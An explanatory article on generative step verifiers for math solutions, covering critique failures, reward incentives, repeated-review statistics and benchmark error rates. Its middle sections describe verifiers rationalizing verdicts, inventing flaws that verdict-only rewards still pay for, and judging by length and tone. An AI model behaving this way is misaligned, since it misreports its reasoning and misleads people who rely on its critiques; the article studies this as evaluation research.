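# Unfaithful, Hallucinated and Inconsistent Critiques from Generative Step Verifiers

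## What a generative step verifier does and how its critiques can fail

A generative step verifier is a language model that checks a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem. For each step, it writes a short examination, called a critique, and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. Developers use these verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to supply rewards when training other models, and to produce comments that a model can use to revise its work. Software often uses only the verdict, while a person who wants to know why a solution failed reads the critique. These verifiers are also called step critics or generative process reward models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists them separately from classifiers that score steps directly.

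The solution below, made up for illustration, contains one mistake. The problem is to solve 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8.

1. Expand the left side: 5x − 10 = 2x + 8.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: 3x − 10 = 8.
3. Move the 10 to the right side: 3x = 8 − 10 = −2.
4. Divide by 3: x = −2/3.

Step 3 moves the −10 across the equals sign without changing its sign. Adding 10 to both sides would have given 3x = 18, so x = 6. The division in Step 4 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from Step 3.

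### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model on one label per solution, normally set by comparing the final answer with a key. Here −2/3 does not match 6, so the solution is labelled "wrong", but the label doesn't show that the error is in step 3. Process supervision gives each step its own label. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, and trained a model on the labels only up to the first incorrect step. The solution above would yield two positive labels and one negative label, with none for later steps. Their step-trained model was better at choosing correct solutions than an outcome-trained one, including in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

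The main worry with outcome labels is that flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. A second slip in step 4 might have produced x = 6, and the whole solution would have passed. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models, so the rates may differ for newer systems.

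According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding a model only for its judgment of the final outcome can also improve its step checking, but only if the model needs its written reasoning to predict the outcome.

### What the verifier receives and returns

The input is the problem and the list of numbered steps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, write the output as a sequence

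$$(c_1, j_1, \dots, c_k, j_k, a)$$

where $c_i$ is the critique of step i, $j_i$ is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and $a$ is the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. Their critic stops at the first error. For the sample solution the right output has labels 1, 1, −1 and then a = 3. ProcessBench uses the same convention but counts steps from zero, so its answer would be 2.

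Benchmarks follow different conventions for step 4. Zheng and colleagues leave such steps out, because a valid derivation from a false premise has no clear label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of recent competition problems, requires a label for every step and counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect. A verifier that approved the division in step 4 would therefore be marked wrong on *Hard2Verify* but would not be scored on that step in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

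Some verifiers return a single score for the whole solution instead. The proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) summarises the problems it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It is also common to combine an overall verdict with feedback on each step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) trained one version of a model to output only a final yes or no, a second to add a label for each step, and a third to also write an explanation before each label.

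### How software reads the verdict

The simplest way to extract a verdict from a critique is to search for a label in an agreed place and ignore the rest of the text. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, have their verifier end its check of each step with `\boxed{correct}` or `\boxed{incorrect}`. Shao and colleagues look for a boxed number after a fixed sentence, and an output without it gets no reward during training.

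Other systems read a probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Once the critique is complete, the software poses a question such as "Is the solution correct?" and looks at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compute the score as

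$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v) + P(\text{No} \mid x, v)}$$

where x is the problem with its solution and v is the critique. If "Yes" has probability 0.06 and "No" has 0.90, the score is about 0.06. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, apply the idea to each step. They use the probability of "Yes", average it over several independently sampled critiques, and can turn the average into a label with a cut-off at 0.5.

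The model computes the verdict from x as well as v, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the critique. An averaged score can also differ from the score of any single critique. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) shows a critique that finds an algebra slip and ends in "No", next to an averaged score of 0.438. The paper normally averages 32 critiques, so a good part of that sample probably leaned towards "Yes". A reader who saw only the printed critique would think the verifier was much surer than it was.

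### Classifiers, prompted judges and the case for writing

A discriminative process reward model is a classifier that gives each step a number and writes no critique. For the sample solution, it might return 0.98, 0.97, 0.12 and 0.40. Lightman and colleagues multiply these numbers to score the solution, which here gives about 0.05. Lee and colleagues take the smallest, 0.12, and found that the choice of rule made little difference. An LLM-as-a-judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate work without being specially trained to do so. It can write critiques in the same format as a generative step verifier, so a reader may not be able to tell from the output alone which of the two produced it.

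Zhang and colleagues set the standard form for verifiers trained to write out their checks. They treated verification as ordinary text prediction, fine-tuning a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct. They also trained a version that wrote out its checking before answering. Their verifier judged whole solutions, and they left training on step labels to later work. In one of their examples, a household buys two streaming services at $10 each with a 20% discount. The solution prices the pair at $8 because it overlooks the word "each". A classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the writing verifier worked out the correct price of $16, answered "No", and gave an averaged score of 0.0015. This example was chosen, but the aggregate results are consistent with it. On a set of grade-school problems, using the verifier to select solutions raised the share solved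 from 73% to 93.4%, and the verifier also beat a more capable model prompted as a judge.

Written critiques have several advantages over bare scores. A person can check the claim that a bundle costs $16, but a score of 0.12 contains no specific claim to check. Writing a critique also lets the model use the step-by-step reasoning that helps it solve problems, and developers can improve accuracy by sampling more critiques. Perhaps the most pressing reason to use written critiques is to check proofs. Shao and colleagues point out that a theorem often has no numerical answer to compare with a key, and that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning anyway. A person or a model therefore has to find the faults in the argument itself.

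The gain in accuracy is less dependable than the early results suggested. On ProcessBench, Rahman and colleagues' model scored 65.7 out of 100 in the version that wrote explanations and 67.5 in the version that only labelled steps. Lee and colleagues compared verifiers in 14 subject areas and found that, outside mathematics, generative step verifiers were uncompetitive and generative verifiers of whole solutions did best. They blame noisy automatic step labels and long solutions that recover from an early mistake. If a critique does not reliably improve the verdict, more of its value has to come from being readable, so it matters a good deal whether the text is true.

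### Five critiques of the sample solution

| Case | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Step 3: "Both sides need +10. That gives 3x = 18, not −2." | Step 3 incorrect |
| Invented error | Step 2: "This subtracts 2x from the left side only, so the equation no longer balances." | Step 2 incorrect |
| Missed error | Step 3: "The constant moves to the right, and 8 − 10 = −2. The arithmetic is fine." | Step 3 correct |
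| Contradictory verdict | Step 3: "Adding 10 to both sides gives 3x = 18, so −2 cannot be right." | Step 3 correct |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | Step 3: "8 − 10 equals 2, not −2." | Step 3 incorrect |

An invented error is a specific fault that the critique reports but the solution does not contain. Step 2 did subtract 2x from both sides, as the missing 2x on the right shows. The verdict on step 2 is also a false alarm, since it marks a correct step as wrong. But a program that checks only whether the whole solution is correct would still get the right answer, "no". The same critique therefore counts as a failure when the program scores individual steps and as a success when it scores the whole solution.

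In the missed error, the verifier accepts a wrong step as correct, and every arithmetic statement in its critique is true. Eight minus ten is −2, but the step should have calculated 8 + 10. Yang and colleagues describe this as typical of the critics they examined, which tended to repeat a step's reasoning when they should have challenged it. In the last row, the verifier correctly judges the step to be wrong, but its critique invents an error in the subtraction, which was done correctly.

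Real critiques can be harder to classify. Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about four consecutive positive even integers, starting at x, whose sum is a perfect square y². The solution concludes from 4x + 12 = y² that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The paper labels this step an error and gives two critiques of it. A small general model restates the step and approves it. The critic that Yang and colleagues trained rejects it on the ground that y need only be even.

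But x is also even. Writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3, so k must be odd, and then 2(k − 1) and 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The solution's conclusion is therefore true, and at most it lacks an argument. The trained critic gave the verdict its makers wanted, but for a false reason, in an example they chose to illustrate a good critique.

### Truth, consistency and faithfulness

These cases call for comparing the critique with three different things.

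A critique can be compared with **the solution** to check whether what it says about the solution is true. This takes some mathematics and sometimes, as with the even integers, more care than the critic's developers applied. The invented error and the wrong reason fail this comparison.

A critique is inconsistent when its text does not support its verdict, the label it gives the step. For example, a critique might say "−2 cannot be right" and then label the step "correct". Here the text is true and the label is wrong, but a reader can notice the inconsistency from the critique and label alone, without having seen the problem.

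A critique is **unfaithful** if its stated reasons did not produce the verdict. Suppose a verifier rejects any solution that ends in a negative fraction, because textbook exercises mostly end in whole numbers, and then writes the sound critique from the first row. The text would be true and the verdict would follow from it, but the mistake in step 3 would have played no part in the rejection. This is rationalization, which means writing reasons to fit a verdict that was reached in some other way. Reading the critique would not expose it, so someone would have to change the input, for instance by submitting a correct solution whose answer is −2/3, and see whether the verifier rejected that too.

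A critique can therefore be false but faithful, or true but unfaithful. The critique that miscalculated 8 − 10 may be faithful if the miscalculation led to the label. Consistency is more closely tied to faithfulness. When a label contradicts the text above it, something other than the text's argument probably determined the label, though a random error in generating one token could also cause the contradiction.

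Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a common form of training encourages models to rationalize. Under a verdict-only reward, which checks the verdict against a label and ignores the critique, a model can decide by length or style and then write judgments that support its decision. Their experiments used models that choose the better of two answers, not step verifiers. They also evaluated the written judgments by comparing them with references drawn from human feedback, which tests whether the judgments are true but not why the model wrote them.

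Authors use the word "faithful" in different senses. Shao and colleagues call a verifier faithful when the problems it lists exist, which is truth in the terms above. They observe that a verifier trained only on its scores could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing imaginary problems. They therefore add meta-verification, a second check of whether the listed problems exist and justify the score.

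Two other failures do not fit into a table of single critiques. Overthinking is continuing to check after it has stopped improving the verdict. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own or related models' output more than quality explains. It shows only in comparisons across many solutions.

### Measuring verdicts

Most studies score verdicts and not critiques. Suppose a verifier labels 200 steps, of which 120 are correct and 80 wrong.

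| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 114 | 6 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Wrong steps | 60 (missed errors) | 20 | 80 |

The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts: 114 of 120, or 95%. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of wrong items that it rejects: 20 of 80, or 25%. "Correct" is the positive class throughout, so a missed error lowers TNR and a false alarm lowers TPR. Plain accuracy is 67%, which sounds tolerable for a verifier that lets three quarters of the errors through. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is harsher:

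$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.95 \cdot 0.25}{0.95 + 0.25} \approx 0.40$$

In Hard2Verify, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct, so a program that accepted every step would be right 58% of the time but have a balanced F1 of zero. Some real models come close to that. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced F1 of 24.7% and an ordinary average of TPR and TNR of 56.2%, which together imply that one rate is about 98% and the other about 14%. The 14% must be the share of wrong steps that the model caught, since Pandit and colleagues also found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct.

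None of these numbers depends on the critiques. The critique that got 8 − 10 wrong counts as a correct rejection, just like the sound one. If the scoring is by whole solution, the critique that invented a fault in step 2 also counts as a correct rejection.

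## What can be derived about verdict-only training and repeated checking

Training, like scoring, can ignore the critique. The formula for a verdict-only reward is enough on its own to show which critiques receive different rewards. Simple probability shows how quickly small error rates grow when a verifier checks many steps, or checks one solution many times.

### What the reward pays for

Shao and colleagues first trained their proof verifier with the reward

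$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is an expert's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), s′ is the verifier's, and the format term is 1 for an output in the required format and 0 for any other. Nothing else in the text affects the reward.

| Expert's score | Critique | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names the real fatal flaw | 0 | 1 |
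| 0 | Invents a fatal flaw | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Names the real flaw but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Invents a minor flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Invents a fatal flaw | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Invents a flaw but gives full marks | 1 | 1 |

An invented flaw reduces the reward on a correct proof as soon as it lowers the score, so training discourages false alarms, but it doesn't reduce the reward on a flawed proof. The last row is an inconsistent critique, which also receives full reward.

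The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can reinforce invented critiques rather than merely tolerate them. It samples several outputs for the same proof and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If the first four rows of the table were one such group, the average reward would be 0.625. The sound critique and the invented one would both score 0.375 above the average, so GRPO would reinforce them equally. The critique that found the real flaw but called it minor would become less likely.

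Verdict-only training puts some indirect pressure on a verifier to check honestly. The verifier isn't told which proofs are flawed, so if it invents faults everywhere, it loses reward on all the correct ones. Whether this pressure is enough depends on what else predicts the label. Suppose half the proofs are flawed and all scores are 0 or 1. A verifier that looks for real faults, finds them in half the flawed proofs and accepts everything else earns 0.75 on average. A second verifier judges by length and tone, gets 80% of verdicts right, and makes up a fault whenever it rejects a proof. It earns 0.80 on average, so training favours it. If length and tone predicted only 60% of the labels, the first verifier would earn more. This fits the condition reported in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, that the model must need its written reasoning to predict the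 outcome.

The three-level scale also gives a verifier that is merely unsure of the expert's score an incentive to answer 0.5, the score for a minor fault. Suppose the verifier assigns a 40% chance to the expert having given 0, a 40% chance to 1 and a 20% chance to 0.5. Answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.6.

The label can also be wrong about the reasoning. In *JudgeRLVR* (2026), a model writes a critique and then a verdict of 0 or 1, and it earns its reward if the verdict matches a label that depends only on the solution's final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, its label is still 1. A critique that identifies the bad step and rejects the solution then earns nothing, while one that misses the error and accepts the solution earns full reward. Expert scores avoid this problem. To discourage invented faults, meta-verification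 multiplies the reward by a further score for the critique.

### Getting the verdict right by luck

A yes/no verdict is easy to guess. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. They warned that this lets through a lot of poor reasoning on tasks with a high rate of chance success, such as binary decisions, and they left filtering out that reasoning as an open problem. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the same method of selecting attempts for training models as judges, where the answer is usually one of two options.

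A blind guess on a flawed solution with n steps is right half the time if the verifier gives only a yes/no verdict, but one time in n + 1 if it must choose between the n steps and "no error". Suppose a verifier finds the real mistake in 20 of 100 flawed ten-step solutions and guesses evenly on the other 80. With a yes/no verdict, 40 of the guesses are right, so two thirds of its correct verdicts are luck. If it must locate the first error, about 7 guesses are right, and luck accounts for roughly 27% of its correct verdicts. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses the stricter standard for step verifiers, so rejecting a flawed solution but pointing to the wrong step counts as a failure.

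A verifier's guesses are unlikely to be spread evenly over the n + 1 possible verdicts. Mistakes may cluster in the longest or most technical step, and a verifier that always blames that step would then be right more often than one time in n + 1 without checking anything. A verifier can also name the right step for a wrong reason, as in the sample critique that rejected step 3 because "8 − 10 equals 2". A larger set of possible verdicts therefore makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't test the explanation.

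### False alarms across many steps

Step verdicts often feed into a single decision about the solution. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines that decision as the product of the step verdicts, each 1 or 0, so one rejected step is enough to reject the whole solution. If a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability f, and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance that it rejects a correct solution of n steps is

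$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With f = 2% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A verifier that accepts 98% of correct steps would therefore reject about a third of correct solutions.

Independence is a strong assumption here, particularly when the verifier writes all its step critiques in one text and can see its earlier verdicts. If false alarms tend to fall on the same solutions, perhaps because the verifier often wrongly rejects steps in an unusual notation, fewer solutions contain at least one and the figure drops. It could fall as low as 2%, if every false alarm fell on the same 2% of solutions. If false alarms tend to fall on different solutions, the figure rises, but it can never exceed 20 × 2% = 40%, so the figure calculated under independence is close to the worst case.

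Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, derive the same product for a different kind of verifier, one that tells a search program when to abandon a partial solution to a logic puzzle. Their general version doesn't require the checks to be independent, because it uses each check's chance of a false alarm given that there has been none so far. They also show that to keep 90% of correct solutions, a verifier can have a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.5% per step for 20-step solutions, and about half that for 40-step solutions.

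A verifier that often rejects correct work does less damage when there are other chances to succeed. Phua and colleagues took a perfect verifier and made it wrongly abandon about 10% of the promising states it checked. At that rate, a single path with 20 checks would survive only 12% of the time, yet the search still solved 88.6% of the puzzles because many had more than one route to a solution. Similarly, when software picks from several candidate solutions, three of which are correct, a verifier that independently rejects each correct one with probability 33% loses all three only about 4% of the time. A student who submits a single correct solution has no other candidate to fall back on if the verifier rejects it.

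False alarms can also make a verifier look better at catching errors than it is. Take a 20-step solution whose only mistake is in the last step, and a verifier that catches the mistake half the time. With a 2% false-alarm rate on the other 19 steps, it rejects the solution with probability

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 0.66$$

The verifier catches the real mistake in 50 of those 66 percentage points. In the other 16, it approves the incorrect step and flags only correct ones. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rest entirely on false alarms, even though nothing in this example rewards inventing errors.

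### Rejecting after any objection

Repeating the review is an obvious way to catch more errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, use the strictest way of combining reviews: reject the solution if any of them reports an error. Medicine has long had the same rule for combining diagnostic tests, and Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give formulas for any number of tests. In medicine a positive result means disease, which here corresponds to an error. Converted to this setting, with k independent reviews that share the same rates, they become

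$$\text{TNR}_k = 1 - (1 - \text{TNR})^k, \qquad \text{TPR}_k = \text{TPR}^k$$

The table starts from a reviewer that catches a flawed solution half the time and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Reviews | Flawed solutions caught | Correct solutions rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 0.87 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 34% | 0.80 |
| 16 | almost 100% | 56% | 0.61 |
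| 64 | almost 100% | 96% | 0.07 |

Balanced F1 peaks at four reviews. After that there are few errors left to catch, while false alarms keep piling up.

Eight reviews may still be worth doing if people must read whatever passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of solutions an expert reads per correct one found. If one candidate in ten is correct, the expert reads 5.7 solutions for each correct one after a single review. Eight reviews cut that to 1.05 but lose a third of the correct solutions.

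Majority voting avoids most of the false alarms but may catch no more errors than a single review. If each independent review catches a flaw half the time, a majority of nine also catches it half the time. If each catches it 30% of the time, the majority catches it only about 10% of the time. Majority voting barely helped in tests by Huang and colleagues, who give much the same explanation, that each review is unlikely to notice an error, so most reviews miss it.

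If the reviews were independent, requiring two objections out of eight instead of one would catch 96.5% of flawed solutions and reject only about 6% of correct ones. The table also assumes independence, but reviews of the same text by the same model are probably far from independent.

### When reviews make the same mistakes

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe how correlation affects the rule of acting on any positive result. For the reviews considered here, the catch rate falls below 99.6% if reviews tend to miss the same errors, and the false-alarm rate falls below 34% if they tend to wrongly flag the same correct solutions. Negative correlation would raise both rates. Whatever the correlation, eight such reviews catch between 50% and 100% of flawed solutions and reject between 5% and 40% of correct ones.

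The drop in the catch rate can be large. Suppose half the flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each review has a 90% chance of catching an obvious flaw and a 10% chance of catching a subtle one. The average is still 50%, but eight reviews catch nearly all the obvious flaws and only 57% of the subtle ones, for a total of about 78%. If the verifier cannot detect half the flaws at all, the catch rate cannot exceed 50%, however many reviews it runs.

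The same is true of false alarms. If 10% of correct solutions contain something that provokes an objection in 41% of reviews, and the rest provoke one in 1% of reviews, the average is again 5%. Eight reviews would then reject about 17% of correct solutions, half the rate expected if the reviews were independent.

Nie and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of variation is real. If reviews were independent and rates were fixed, adding votes should separate flawed from correct solutions increasingly well. Nie and colleagues varied the number of objections needed to reject a solution, while allowing at most 5% of correct solutions to be rejected. On a set of Putnam competition problems, 16 reviews caught 41.4% of flawed solutions and 64 reviews caught 39.7%.

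Shao and colleagues' proof search keeps refining proofs until one passes all 64 reviews or the search has run for 16 rounds. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent reviews, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. For it to pass half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.1%. Yet they report that proofs of the fully solved problems did pass all 64. Their verifier may raise few false alarms, or its false alarms may be concentrated on particular proofs. The search also rewrites proofs in response to critiques, so the proofs that pass are partly those revised to avoid objections, whether or not the objections were sound.

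### How often this happens

These derivations don't establish how often trained verifiers invent errors. The reward formula shows that training doesn't penalise a false reason for a correct rejection, but a model that already checks carefully may continue to do so. The luck calculation requires the rate at which the verifier guesses, and the accumulation formulas require its actual error rates and how they vary between solutions.

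Those quantities can differ greatly between models on the same task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges rule on answers that other models argue over. Reviewers called 30–75% of one weak judge's correct rejections "lucky" because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. Judges in a Qwen3.5 pairing worked out or evaluated the answer for themselves in essentially every correct verdict. These were debate judges, so neither figure carries over to step verifiers. Measuring the rates for step verifiers requires labelled solutions and reading the critiques.

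## What benchmarks with human step labels show about missed errors and false alarms

Most of what researchers know about the error rates of step verifiers comes from two expert-labelled mathematics benchmarks. ProcessBench contains solutions by open models from 2024 and earlier, and Hard2Verify contains proofs that frontier models wrote in 2025. On both, most verifiers fail on a larger share of flawed work than of correct work. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the prompt and on what the labellers counted as an error.

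### Classifiers and prompted critics on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer, up to a limit of five. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but on only 48% of the flawed ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the solutions that people find hardest to judge, and verifiers may well do worse on those.

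On this first-error task, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step.

The prompted critics were general models from 2024. Averaged over the four sets, balanced F1 was 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, 71.5 for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o. Classifiers released by others scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained their own classifier on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, which scored 56.5. They suspect the low scores come from the automatic labels used to train many classifiers, which rate a step by how often continuing from it leads to the right answer.

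This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique, because the classifiers had at most 8 billion parameters, while the better open critics had 32 to 72 billion and used voting over eight samples. Among small models, the order reverses. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a critic, scored 32.6, well below the 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on human labels.

The separate accuracies, in percent, are more informative than the averages.

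| Verifier (2024) | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | GSM8K: first error located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 74.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.3 | 81.6 | 68.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9 | 72.5 | 90.5 | 28.2 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 95.3 | 53.1 | 86.3 | 29.8 |
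| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100.0 | 7.7 | 98.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 44.4 | 0.8 | 32.0 |

On harder problems, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o both found fewer errors. Llama-3.3-70B still passed nearly all correct solutions, but GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 34%. The last two rows show one small model passing almost everything and another almost nothing, so weakness alone doesn't determine whether a verifier misses errors or raises false alarms.

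A low pass rate may also come from outputs that contain no usable answer. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave a single answer instead of voting over eight, it passed only 20% of the correct GSM8K solutions and located none of the errors. A model that really rejected 80% of solutions would have located some errors by chance, so many of its outputs were probably unusable. QwQ-32B-Preview passed 67% of correct GSM8K solutions with a single answer and 95% with voting. Some of that gain may come from voting making up for unusable outputs, and some from votes cancelling out occasional false alarms.

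### Frontier proofs and the drift toward accepting everything

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write 200 solutions. Nearly four fifths of the solutions answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs, so knowing the final answer isn't enough to verify them. The 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree, spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and 63 minutes reviewing it. The work took more than 500 hours and produced labels for 1,860 steps. Based on the published percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

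Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers in October 2025, first asking for a label on every step. The table gives a selection, in percent.

| Verifier (October 2025) | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps caught (TNR) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
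| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (classifier) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 |

Down the list, TNR falls toward zero while TPR rises slowly toward 100%. The weaker verifiers accept nearly every step, and they differ from GPT-5 almost entirely in how many errors they miss. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need a minimum level of that ability before it can check anything. That seems plausible, since a model that can't follow an argument will rarely have a specific objection to it.

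Qwen2.5-7B is one exception to this pattern, since it missed more errors and raised more false alarms than GPT-5. It caught only 13% of wrong steps, about as few as GPT-4.1, and rejected 16% of correct ones, nearly three times GPT-5's rate.

On the first-error task that both benchmarks share, the classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and on Hard2Verify it located the first error in only two of 158 flawed solutions. Hard2Verify has harder problems, but its solutions also come from stronger models and its labelling rules are stricter, so the drop can't be attributed to problem difficulty alone.

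Pandit and colleagues read some of the outputs of Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking open model from ByteDance, to see what it had accepted. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then matched their coefficients as if they were equal everywhere. For example, x² and 3x − 2 are equal at x = 1, but their coefficients differ. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases. It covered numbers that are an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3, but omitted those less than 1/3 above an even integer. Seed-OSS-36B approved that too. Both errors are omissions, which a verifier can easily overlook if it only checks what is written.

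### How many correct solutions do verifiers reject?

GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 6% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 12%. Solutions there average 9.3 steps, so if false alarms were independent from step to step, GPT-5 would reject about 42% of correct solutions of that length and Gemini 69%. They actually rejected 14% (6 of 42) and 19% (8 of 42) of correct solutions. The false alarms may cluster in a few solutions, or many may fall on the correct steps of flawed solutions, for instance just before the step that the experts marked. Correct solutions may also be shorter than average.

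Pandit and colleagues obtained these rates by prompting the verifiers to label every step. When they asked the same verifiers directly for the first incorrect step, the false-alarm rates changed a great deal. The table compares the two prompts. Its figures for locating errors under the every-step prompt are derived from the averages they report.

| Verifier (October 2025) | Correct solutions rejected: first-error prompt | Correct solutions rejected: every-step prompt | First error located: first-error prompt | First error located: every-step prompt |
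|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 14% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 19% | 53% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 48% | 10% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 14% | 19% | 46% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 2% | 26% | 24% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12% | 2% | 30% | 20% |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a verifier inspect each one more closely and find errors better. That may explain the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini, but it doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro or gpt-oss-20B, which located about as many errors as before and improved almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to "identify the first incorrect step" suggests there is one. Each of the 42 correct solutions accounts for 2.4 percentage points, so small differences in the first two columns mean little, but Gemini's drop from 20 rejections to 8 is much larger.

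A stricter prompt can help a verifier locate more errors but also make it reject more correct solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on Hard2Verify. The stricter prompt raised the share of flawed solutions in which the model located the first error from 12.8% to 18.0%, or about eight more solutions. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 21%, which means six or seven more correct solutions were rejected. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since a different stricter prompt improved both rates on Omni-MATH when the same model answered without extended reasoning. Pandit and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of 31% for Qwen3-8B on the same 42 Hard2Verify solutions, so the published rates for this model on this benchmark range from 6% to 31%.

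Some false alarms arise from trivial objections. In an example from the same 2026 work, Qwen3-8B rejected a correct step that computed the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle. The objection was about which side was the length and which was the width, but the area is 20 square yards either way.

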